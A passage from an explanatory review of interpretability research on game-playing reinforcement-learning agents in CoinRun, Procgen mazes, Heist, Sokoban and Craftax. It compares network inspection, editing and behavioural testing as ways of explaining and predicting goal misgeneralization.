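| Minimax regret | A way to generate levels that separate the goals; correct rewards there | Intended goal learned with 1% such levels, where ordinary training needed about 10% | Can do worse than ordinary training if regret estimates are poor |
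| Readable tree and retraining | Inputs with names; randomized levels | Randomized levels solved | Much lower scores in some physical tasks |
| Silencing channel 121 | The wrong goal and the channel behind it | Cheese reached in 52.3% of chosen mazes, up from 40.1% | Some successes lost; effect on other mazes unknown |

Concept extrapolation produced a gain of 12.6 percentage points and silencing the channel produced 12.2, but the first gain is more impressive. Armstrong and colleagues put the coin in random places, while the maze result comes from a single cheese position, chosen because the edit was expected to help there.

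Editing the network needs no rewards or further training, and a researcher can reverse it at once. This could help when an agent is too expensive to retrain or when nobody can supply rewards. In the maze, though, the researcher identified the channel's role by studying mazes with moved cheese. The game gives rewards in those mazes automatically, so the researcher could also have trained the agent on them.

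An edit is also limited to what the network already computes. Zeroing a channel can weaken an agent's tendency to head for the corner, and removing the buzzsaw feature can make an agent overlook saws, but neither edit can add a rule the network hasn't learned. Further training can add one, as it did when the CoinRun agent learned to turn back for a coin it had passed.

Retraining produces a different network, so earlier findings about particular channels may no longer hold, and the agent may have learned another substitute for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed location. They then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The line's position had varied during training,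 but its color and shape had always appeared together. Training with lines of several colors would have separated the two, but someone would have had to think of varying the color before training began.

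## Whether the findings carry over to other agents

A maze contains one piece of cheese, so an agent can do well with a few channels that mark where the cheese is. In Heist, another Procgen game, several objects matter at different times. The player reaches a gem by opening up to three locks, collecting a blue key, then a green one, then a red one. In a recent master's project at the University of Cape Town, researchers trained an agent on Heist and studied how it represents its successive targets. The agent had the five-layer design from the CoinRun study and almost always succeeded after about 800 million steps of training with PPO.

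### Blue key first

The researchers built a cross-shaped maze to see how the agent chooses between objects. Each arm held one object, and there were no locks, so the keys had no use. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

The researchers discovered this preference by running the agent, not by looking inside it. Anyone who knew the training levels could have suspected it, because the blue key always came first in them. The agent still navigated well but pursued a key with nothing to open, which resembles goal misgeneralization. But the figure covers only the first object, so it doesn't show how often the agent went on to the gem.

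### The same channels for every object

The researchers next had the agent walk through a T-shaped maze. At every step they made four versions of the picture, identical except for the object at the end of the path, which was the blue, green or red key or the gem. They then averaged each channel over its whole grid. The same channels responded in all four versions, but at different levels. If the network had a separate channel for each object, different channels should have responded in each version.

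As the agent walked, a channel's four averages rose and fell together, with a typical correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth. This is weak evidence of shared channels, because the four pictures had the same walls and player position, which would make the averages move together anyway. The consistent gaps between the averages are more informative, since only the object could have caused them.

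Over a whole game, average activations jumped each time the agent collected something. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. When the researchers laid this channel over the maze, activations were strongly negative in the regions the agent still had to visit. After the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose to nearly zero. The channel seems to mark what the agent still has to do, whichever object is involved.

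To test this, the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze, a method they call clamping. The walls stayed the same, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it always went to the object in the remaining arm. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the clamped arms. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to have this effect.

A cruder edit also worked. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key 94 percent of the time. They think this makes the activations at the start of a game resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone. For example, if a channel averages −12.6 at the start and −8 once the agent has the blue key, adding 4.8 at the start gives −7.8, close to the later average. But this also raises the activations around the other objects, so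 the pattern of activations still differs from that of the later stage.

This explanation doesn't cover the other offsets. Subtracting 5.8 in the same layer sent the agent to the red key 52 percent of the time, and the researchers are unsure why. Adding 0.30 in the second layer sent it to the red key 75 percent of the time. They acknowledge that it is difficult to know in advance which offset will send the agent to which object.

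They also tried setting a single cell of one channel to different values. Most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The author warns that such edits exploit structure in the weights and don't reproduce how the network normally works. The offsets may likewise redirect the agent through a pathway it doesn't use when it chooses a target itself. Clamping to zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

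### Sparse autoencoders

A network can store separate features as overlapping mixtures of channels, in which case no single channel would show them. Researchers often look for such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a list of activations h into a longer list of features z and then tries to reconstruct h. In its simplest form, training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and β sets the balance between the two. Ideally, each feature then responds to one thing.

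The Heist researchers trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four times as many features as channels. The agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals, so the autoencoders had kept the information it needed. But the features were no more specific than the channels. A single feature, like a single channel, could redirect the agent toward several different objects, depending on its value. The researchers conclude that the way objects share features and channels is a real property of the network.

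Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and the only feedback it gets is whether the game accepts each move. One feature was active mostly at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. That move is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the feature matches the agent's habit of trying one rule first and switching if the game rejects the move.

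The features predicted the agent's choices less well as a group. For each bucket, Tan and colleagues grouped all the features that were right at least 80 percent of the time, counting a feature as right if the agent chose that bucket when the feature was active. At least one feature in the group was active every time the agent chose the bucket, but when at least one was active, the agent chose the bucket only 51 percent of the time. This can happen because the features' mistakes add up. Suppose three features are all active on the same 80 decisions where the agent chooses the bucket, and each is also active on a different 20 where it doesn't. Each feature is right 80 percent of the time, but the group is right in only 80 of 140 cases, or 57 percent.

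Their training objective also had a third term, which rewarded features for reproducing the scores the agent gives to its possible actions. Every action includes choosing a bucket, so this term made bucket features more likely. The Heist autoencoders worked on layers well before the action. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that an autoencoder can find what an agent is pursuing.

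### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The Sokoban agents give a better idea of how much inspection can reveal. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Unlike the CoinRun and maze agents, these agents have memory, and their three convolutional layers run three times before every move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. One probe used only the 32 activations at a given square in one layer to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, its predictions often link boxes to targets. Probes that received the board itself instead of the activations did far worse, so the network had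 apparently already computed the plan and the probe only had to decode it.

To check whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a list of weights for each possible answer, and adding those weights to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of levels, compared with 27.8 percent for random edits of similar size. In levels where a box had a short and a long route, the agent pushed it along the long one 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random edits.

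Those levels were simple, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on hard ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 90 percent accuracy, and editing the network's plan changed a box's direction as intended in about half of cases.

In the later work that identified channels for planned movements, Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route dead-ends at a wall, negative activations spread back from the wall and erase the route. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main structures in four more networks they had trained separately. Nobody has explained the CoinRun or maze agent in this much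 detail.

### Failures on unfamiliar levels

This understanding led to one result that comes close to predicting behavior from an agent's internals. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target side by side at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The plan maps suggested that the agent searches backward from the far end, a little farther with each round of computation. If so, it should fail when the corridor is long and it has to move at once, and it should need more time for longer corridors.

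They tested this with 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, sometimes making the agent stand still for a few steps before its first move. With the shortest corridors, it solved at least half of the levels without any extra steps, but with the longest it needed three extra steps to do the same. The maps showed that it first planned to push the box onto the target, and that the plan changed when the search reached the entrance.

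The unaltered agent failed without extra steps on levels built to be difficult, and Bush and colleagues explained the failures from its internals. But they present their expectation that it would fail together with the results, and did not record it beforehand. Researchers also knew that agents of this type solve more levels when they have time to think, which made trouble with long corridors easier to guess. And the agent was trying to solve the levels, so it failed through lack of skill rather than by pursuing the wrong goal.

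Behavioral testing revealed another failure. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers, which accept only boards of 10 by 10 squares, so that the rest could run on larger ones. The altered agent solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed all larger ones, however much time it had to compute. When they later inspected the network, they found that the activations representing a plan faded as the route grew longer, because training on small boards had never required long routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. On much larger boards the plans faded again, and with larger multipliers they could become chaotic.

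The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so it should favor short routes. From the way the network builds plans, Taufeeque and colleagues hypothesized that it instead takes whichever route first connects a box with a target, which is usually the shortest. To test this, they placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter.

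This preference differs from the reward, and ordinary play would rarely reveal it. The researchers inferred it from the network and confirmed it with an experiment, but they had to edit the agent's memory to do this, and the preference appears harmless. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes its plan for reasons they can't explain. Even the most detailed account of a game-playing agent therefore does not predict all its choices.

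### Looking for one channel per goal

Searching for one channel per goal would not have explained the agent's choices in Heist. In the first layer, several single channels detect the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90 percent accuracy, but finding them doesn't reveal where the agent will go. The same was true of the coin detector in CoinRun. In the later layers, where the agent seems to choose its target, the search would have found no separate channels, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't distinguish between its targets.

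Probes can mislead in the opposite direction. One probe on the Heist network's third layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3 percent accuracy. But the agent collects the keys in a fixed order, so its target is the first key in that order still in the picture, and a probe could succeed just by detecting which keys are left.

*Searching for Goals* studied an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. Probes accurately predicted the agent's likely subgoals from its activations, but so did probes given only the game's observations. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Changing the network's own weights worked better. The study retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights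 was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. What the agent pursues may therefore depend on weights that link situations to actions, without any activation that represents the goal. The Sokoban agent's preference for the first route to connect is also built into its weights, and no single channel represents it.

The Heist researchers suggest that their network shares channels because its game has several goals, whereas the maze has one. That is plausible, but their network also had only five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network, and it trained on unlimited levels. Training the five-layer network on the maze game would help separate the effect of the number of goals from that of network size. Most of their results also come from one saved copy of the network, and the roles of individual channels changed during training.

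## What inspection added to behavioral testing

Moving the coin and the cheese exposed the two agents' wrong goals, and inspection had not predicted either failure. Hilton and colleagues had already inspected the CoinRun network in detail, but their findings had not led anyone to expect it to run past a coin. Mini and colleagues chose the maze network because earlier tests had shown that it pursued the wrong goal.

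Inspection did reveal other things first, mostly about how the networks work. The table sorts the main results, and some from other games, into explanations of behavior already seen, predictions about an edited network and forecasts about an unaltered one.

| Finding | What found it first | Could a cheap test have found it? | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent dies after an enemy hides a saw | Running the agent | Yes | Explanation |
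| CoinRun network briefly detects a coin or saw that isn't there | Value estimates, then attribution | Not from deaths and coins alone | Explanation |
| Removing the buzzsaw feature makes the agent hit saws | Inspection | No | Edit prediction |
| CoinRun network has more than one way to detect saws | Editing the network | No | Explanation |
| CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin | Test | Yes | None beforehand |
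| Value function favors the end wall, but policy just runs right | Inspection, then a test with a permeable wall | Partly | Explanation |
| Mouse passes the cheese and heads for the corner | Test | Yes | None beforehand |
| Eleven channels track the cheese | Inspection | Partly | Edit prediction |
| Silencing channel 121 helps the mouse reach cheese at the bottom right | Inspection | No | Edit prediction |
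| Heist agent takes a useless key first | Test | Yes | None beforehand |
| Sokoban agent fails at long corridors when it must move at once | Inspection | Yes, once someone thought of corridors | Close to a forecast |
| DistShift agent has no rule for finding the goal | Reading its decision tree | Yes | Close to a forecast |

There is no forecast for CoinRun or the maze. The corridor and decision-tree results come closest to one, but the researchers did not record either prediction beforehand, and both agents seem to have failed because they lacked skill rather than because they pursued a wrong goal.

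Quick tests could have found most of the results about behavior. Procgen levels take almost no time to generate, and once someone has thought of moving an object, they can run the agent and see what it does. Inspection has a clearer advantage for findings about the network itself. Someone could watch the CoinRun agent dodge saws on a million ordinary levels without learning that it has more than one way of detecting them. Knowing this helps little in deciding whether to trust the agent on a new level, but it matters to anyone who plans to change the agent by removing a single feature.

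It is less clear that inspection was needed to tell whether the network detects cheese that the mouse walks past. A video can't show this, but a researcher could delete the cheese from the picture and check whether the action probabilities change, which requires only the policy's output. If they do, the network must have detected the cheese. Inspection also located this information in the eleven channels, which made the steering experiments possible.

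### Predictions from the training alone

A person can also predict an agent's behavior by reasoning about its training, without looking inside it or running it on shifted levels. The maze project included an informal trial of this. In early 2023, shortly before the first results appeared, Alex Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under his online name, TurnTrout. He described the network's training and invited readers to predict what the network would do with cheese in new places and what his team could change by editing the network. The team had recorded its own predictions during the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias.

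Before the results were public, five readers described the behavior they expected. All of them thought the mouse would often head for the top right but would take the cheese if it was close enough. Two thought the cheese had to be close to the mouse, and two thought it had to be close to the top-right corner. The fifth expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese in very small mazes but to visit the top-right region first in very large ones. The regressions on distances later gave some evidence that the cheese's distance from the mouse and its distance from the corner both mattered.

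For each distance, one reader estimated the probability that the mouse would take the cheese more often when that distance was shorter. The reader gave 90 percent to the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right square, which had the strongest effect. The walking distance from the decision square to the cheese got 73 percent, and tests on edited mazes confirmed that effect. The straight-line distance between the same two squares got 70 percent, but the evidence for it remained weak. The reader gave the highest probability, 92 percent, to the number of steps between the cheese and the corner, but that coefficient changed sign when the analysis included the other distances.

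Some predictions did worse. Another reader expected straight-line distance to matter and walking distance not to, but results from the edited mazes contradict this. The reader with the detailed probabilities would have been surprised if the mouse reached the cheese more than 30 percent of the time in two of the maze's other quarters. That was probably too pessimistic for mazes of 15 by 15 squares, where the unedited mouse in the later experiment reached cheese in the far bottom-right corner 40.1 percent of the time.

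The readers had some help from the invitation, which described the network as a known case of goal misgeneralization and linked to the original paper. It also revealed much of the answer by defining a decision square as a place where the mouse must choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. One reader had talked with the team about its results. Still, the readers reasoned mostly about the training, and someone who knew only where the cheese had always been could have guessed the general pattern. A forecast based on the network's internals would have to be more precise to add much to such guesses, for example by predicting which way the mouse will turn in a particular maze.

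### How the predictions about editing fared

The readers also gave probabilities for what the team would be able to do to the network and what it would conclude:

| Prediction | Readers' probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An edit can halve how often the mouse gets the cheese, with little effect on trips to the corner | 85–92% | Probably true |
| An edit can reduce it by 99 percent | 55–60% | Not shown |
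| A linear probe halfway through the network can locate the cheese with over 70 percent accuracy | 60–80% | No figure in the first write-up |
| In three-quarters of mazes, editing at most 0.1 percent of activations can send the mouse to a range of places | 20–62% | Partly shown |
| The network plans toward a single goal | 0.5–10% | Team inferred several goals |

These ranges leave out one answer that gave 80 percent to a single goal. Its writer mentioned recent work on Heist, so they probably answered long after the results were public.

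The cheese vector cut the median probability of turning toward the cheese by 96 percent. This is the probability of one move, not of getting the cheese, but a drop this large makes it very likely that an edit can halve how often the mouse gets the cheese.

The steering prediction is harder to score. Setting one cell of channel 55 changes 0.003 percent of the layer's activations, and setting one cell in each of the eleven channels changes 0.03 percent, so both edits are well within the limit. But the agent was hard to steer in one of the first three random mazes that Mini and colleagues displayed. The later path scores don't show whether steering works in three-quarters of mazes.

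One reader was 75 percent confident that the team could not easily edit the network to make the mouse reach the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Turner later guessed that the mouse could be made to reach the top left 50 percent of the time and the bottom right 14 percent of the time, which would make the prediction right only for the bottom right.

The prediction about goals may be impossible to score. One reader gave a 60 percent probability to the agent having several goals that depend on context, which is what the team concluded. Two others gave 70 and 99 percent to something stranger than either one goal or several. No experiment so far has shown which description is correct.

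TurnTrout also asked readers to predict how often the mouse's most probable move would be the one that led to the highest value estimate. An answer would have shown whether the policy and the value function disagreed, as they did in CoinRun. The readers' predictions varied widely. For decision squares in shifted mazes, one reader gave an 85 percent chance that the two would match at least three-quarters of the time, and another gave 20 percent. Mini and colleagues mention work on this comparison that they hoped to release later, but their write-up does not include the result.

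The team promised a retrospective with its own answers in the invitation, and a review of its predictions in the first write-up. It appears to have published neither. In the comments on the write-up, Turner said that the team did not have answers to all the questions, and that he had included some of them so that readers could not tell what the team had found.

Without a retrospective, outsiders can't check how often the team's own predictions failed. According to the write-up, shard theory had correctly predicted an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese, but the evidence for that effect later weakened. One reader of the invitation had suggested recording conditional predictions, which state what to expect if a given assumption is true and if it is false. Without these, people can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption behind it.

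### Hundreds of agents with the same training

Behavioral testing works only if researchers think of the relevant shift and can build it. Once they have built it, they can repeat the test on many agents, which may reveal differences they would miss by studying a single network.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which suggested that it followed color more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed a problem with this test when they tried to reproduce the result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The program draws the maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. Shrinking made a line invisible about half the time, but a gem only about 20 percent of the time, so in many trials the gem may have been the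 only object the agent could see.

They therefore built a simpler version, with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends, and objects in pure colors that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

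The researchers ran every agent on the same 1,000 test levels. A trained agent took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random, so they could distinguish a different preference from a loss of skill. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object 80 percent of the time counted as a full preference.

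Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

The likely reason is that the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue grids. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so a yellow line appears in the red and green grids but not the blue one. Suppose the background is black and an agent has learned to find the line using only the green grid. To this agent, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, and a red line is invisible. It should choose a green line over a yellow gem, as if it cared about shape, but a yellow gem over a red line, as if it cared about color. An agent that uses only the red grid should make the opposite choices.

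To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to a red line, and the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second. The choice of color grid therefore explains much but not all of the behavior.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. If such agents occur once in 512 training runs, a study of 100 agents would miss them about 82 percent of the time, and a study of one network would almost certainly miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an account of one trained network may not hold after retraining with a different seed. This is a concern for the CoinRun and maze studies because their most detailed findings each come from a single network.

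These agents would also be a good test of forecasting from internals, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not try. The filters in a network's first layer have separate weights for the red and green grids. A researcher could compare these weights, or use attribution to see which grid matters more, and then forecast whether the agent will choose a red or a green line. The agents' training differed only in the seed, so knowing how they were trained would not be enough to predict each one's choice.

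### Predicting which goal wins

In the May 2026 paper *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, researchers tried to predict agents' preferences from their training history. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Many agents then trained on another object, such as a red ring. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

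The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depended on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs of objects. The scores come from the agent's own choices, so these predictions extrapolate from behavior. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color, and preferences from early training often persisted after training on another goal.

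To predict preferences from training alone, the researchers treated an object's value as the sum of its features' values and simulated how training would change those values. In the simplest version, training raises the goal's value to a fixed ceiling, and the goal's features share the increase equally. Suppose the ceiling is 4 and all values start at 0. After training on a red cross, red and cross are each worth 2. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object starts at 2 because red is already worth 2. Training adds only 2 more, which makes red worth 3 and ring worth 1.

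Cross is still worth 2, so this agent should prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its latest goal was a ring. Under the formula, the probability is about 73 percent. If the agent had trained only on the red ring, ring would have been worth 2 instead of 1. The real agents behaved similarly. When two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

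In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, whose networks each have 4.8 million weights. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two, and did so better than a version that used only the latest goal. A version that left out the order of the goals did nearly as well, even though order clearly affected the agents, so the model may not capture that effect properly.

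These predictions are about unaltered agents in situations unlike their training, and they use nothing from inside the networks. But they depend on the 57 numbers, which came from tests of other agents. The researchers also trained only one agent for each training history. The model must make the same prediction for two agents with the same history, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such agents can have opposite preferences.

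### What looking inside could add

Inspection could in principle distinguish two agents that have the same training and behave alike on every available test, such as the hypothetical agents Coin and Right. Neither a model of the training nor more tests on familiar levels could distinguish them.

Inspection can also suggest which tests to run. Maps of the Sokoban agent's plans, for example, led Bush and colleagues to build their corridor levels. In CoinRun, the attributions on coins and walls could have prompted someone to test levels that separate the two. Inspection gives testers a list of things the network responds to, which they can vary one by one, instead of having to think of every shift themselves as they would if they looked only at behavior.

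Knowing why an agent fails could also help people choose a remedy. If the mouse could not detect cheese on the left side of the maze, it would need to see cheese there during training. Since it apparently does detect the cheese, it needs practice choosing between the corner and distant cheese. The difference hardly matters here, because placing the cheese at random would provide both kinds of training. The explanation would be more useful if new training levels were expensive and designers had to choose which ones to build.

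An agent's network can also contain information that never affects how it plays. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* describes a small student project on an agent that plays Ms. Pacman. One feature was active only when the player was losing its last life. It pushed the agent toward moving up and to the right, but by then the joystick had no effect.

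DuPlessie concludes that the agent's output alone could not have revealed such a feature, and that learning it brought no benefit in training. Both claims seem too strong. The feature affects the scores the agent gives to its actions, so a record of these scores during the death animation might show its effect. And because the agent learns by estimating future reward, recognizing that no more reward is coming would make its estimates more accurate.

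Inspection would be most valuable when researchers can't test an agent under the changed conditions. Moving a coin in a game level is easy, but some situations an AI system may face are too dangerous to stage or too unusual to foresee. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a limited set of tests can't fully capture how a system will behave in such situations. A sufficiently complete account of a network might support the claim that the network contains no mechanism for some undesirable behavior. The review describes predicting behavior as harder than monitoring it, but more desirable.

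The review suggests that narrower claims may be possible sooner. For example, if researchers could identify all of a network's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the system probably can't explain how to make them. According to the review, understanding a system's goals should also make its behavior more predictable across many contexts. But as of 2025, it described interpretability as far from being able to mathematically prove important properties of large, general systems.

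### How far the two games support this case

The distance regressions and the 2026 model both made useful predictions without using the agents' internals. The review's view that accurate prediction is arguably impossible without internals therefore seems too strong for simple games. However, both methods succeeded partly because the researchers already knew which places or features to include, and they may not know this for a more complicated system.

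The CoinRun network also shows how difficult it is to find every relevant component. Its designers built it to be readable, but someone relying on their list of features could have wrongly concluded that the edited network could no longer detect saws.

Methods that work on such small networks may not work on larger ones. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on interpretability research, describes methods that succeeded on artificially simple networks but failed on real language models. It also reports that using them for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than using simpler methods. The commentary is a broad summary and does not test game-playing agents, but the CoinRun and maze studies provide no evidence against it.

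The maze researchers also knew which mazes to compare and which behavior to explain because they already knew about the failure. An inspector who didn't know what might go wrong would have had to find the few important channels among 128 in one layer alone, with no particular reason to compare the corner with the cheese.

The most serious difficulty is that a feature's role can change on shifted levels, as the results for channel 121 and the CoinRun coin feature suggest. If researchers can't build the shifted levels, they have to label features using familiar levels and can't check whether the labels still hold.

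Researchers may be able to imitate part of a distribution shift by editing the network instead of the levels. One CoinRun feature responded to long left-facing walls, such as the wall at the end of a level. Before anyone tested the agent with the coin moved, a researcher could have removed this feature on ordinary levels, left the coin feature in place, and checked whether the value estimate fell. A large fall would have suggested that the value function depended heavily on the wall, but not that the policy was steering the agent toward it.
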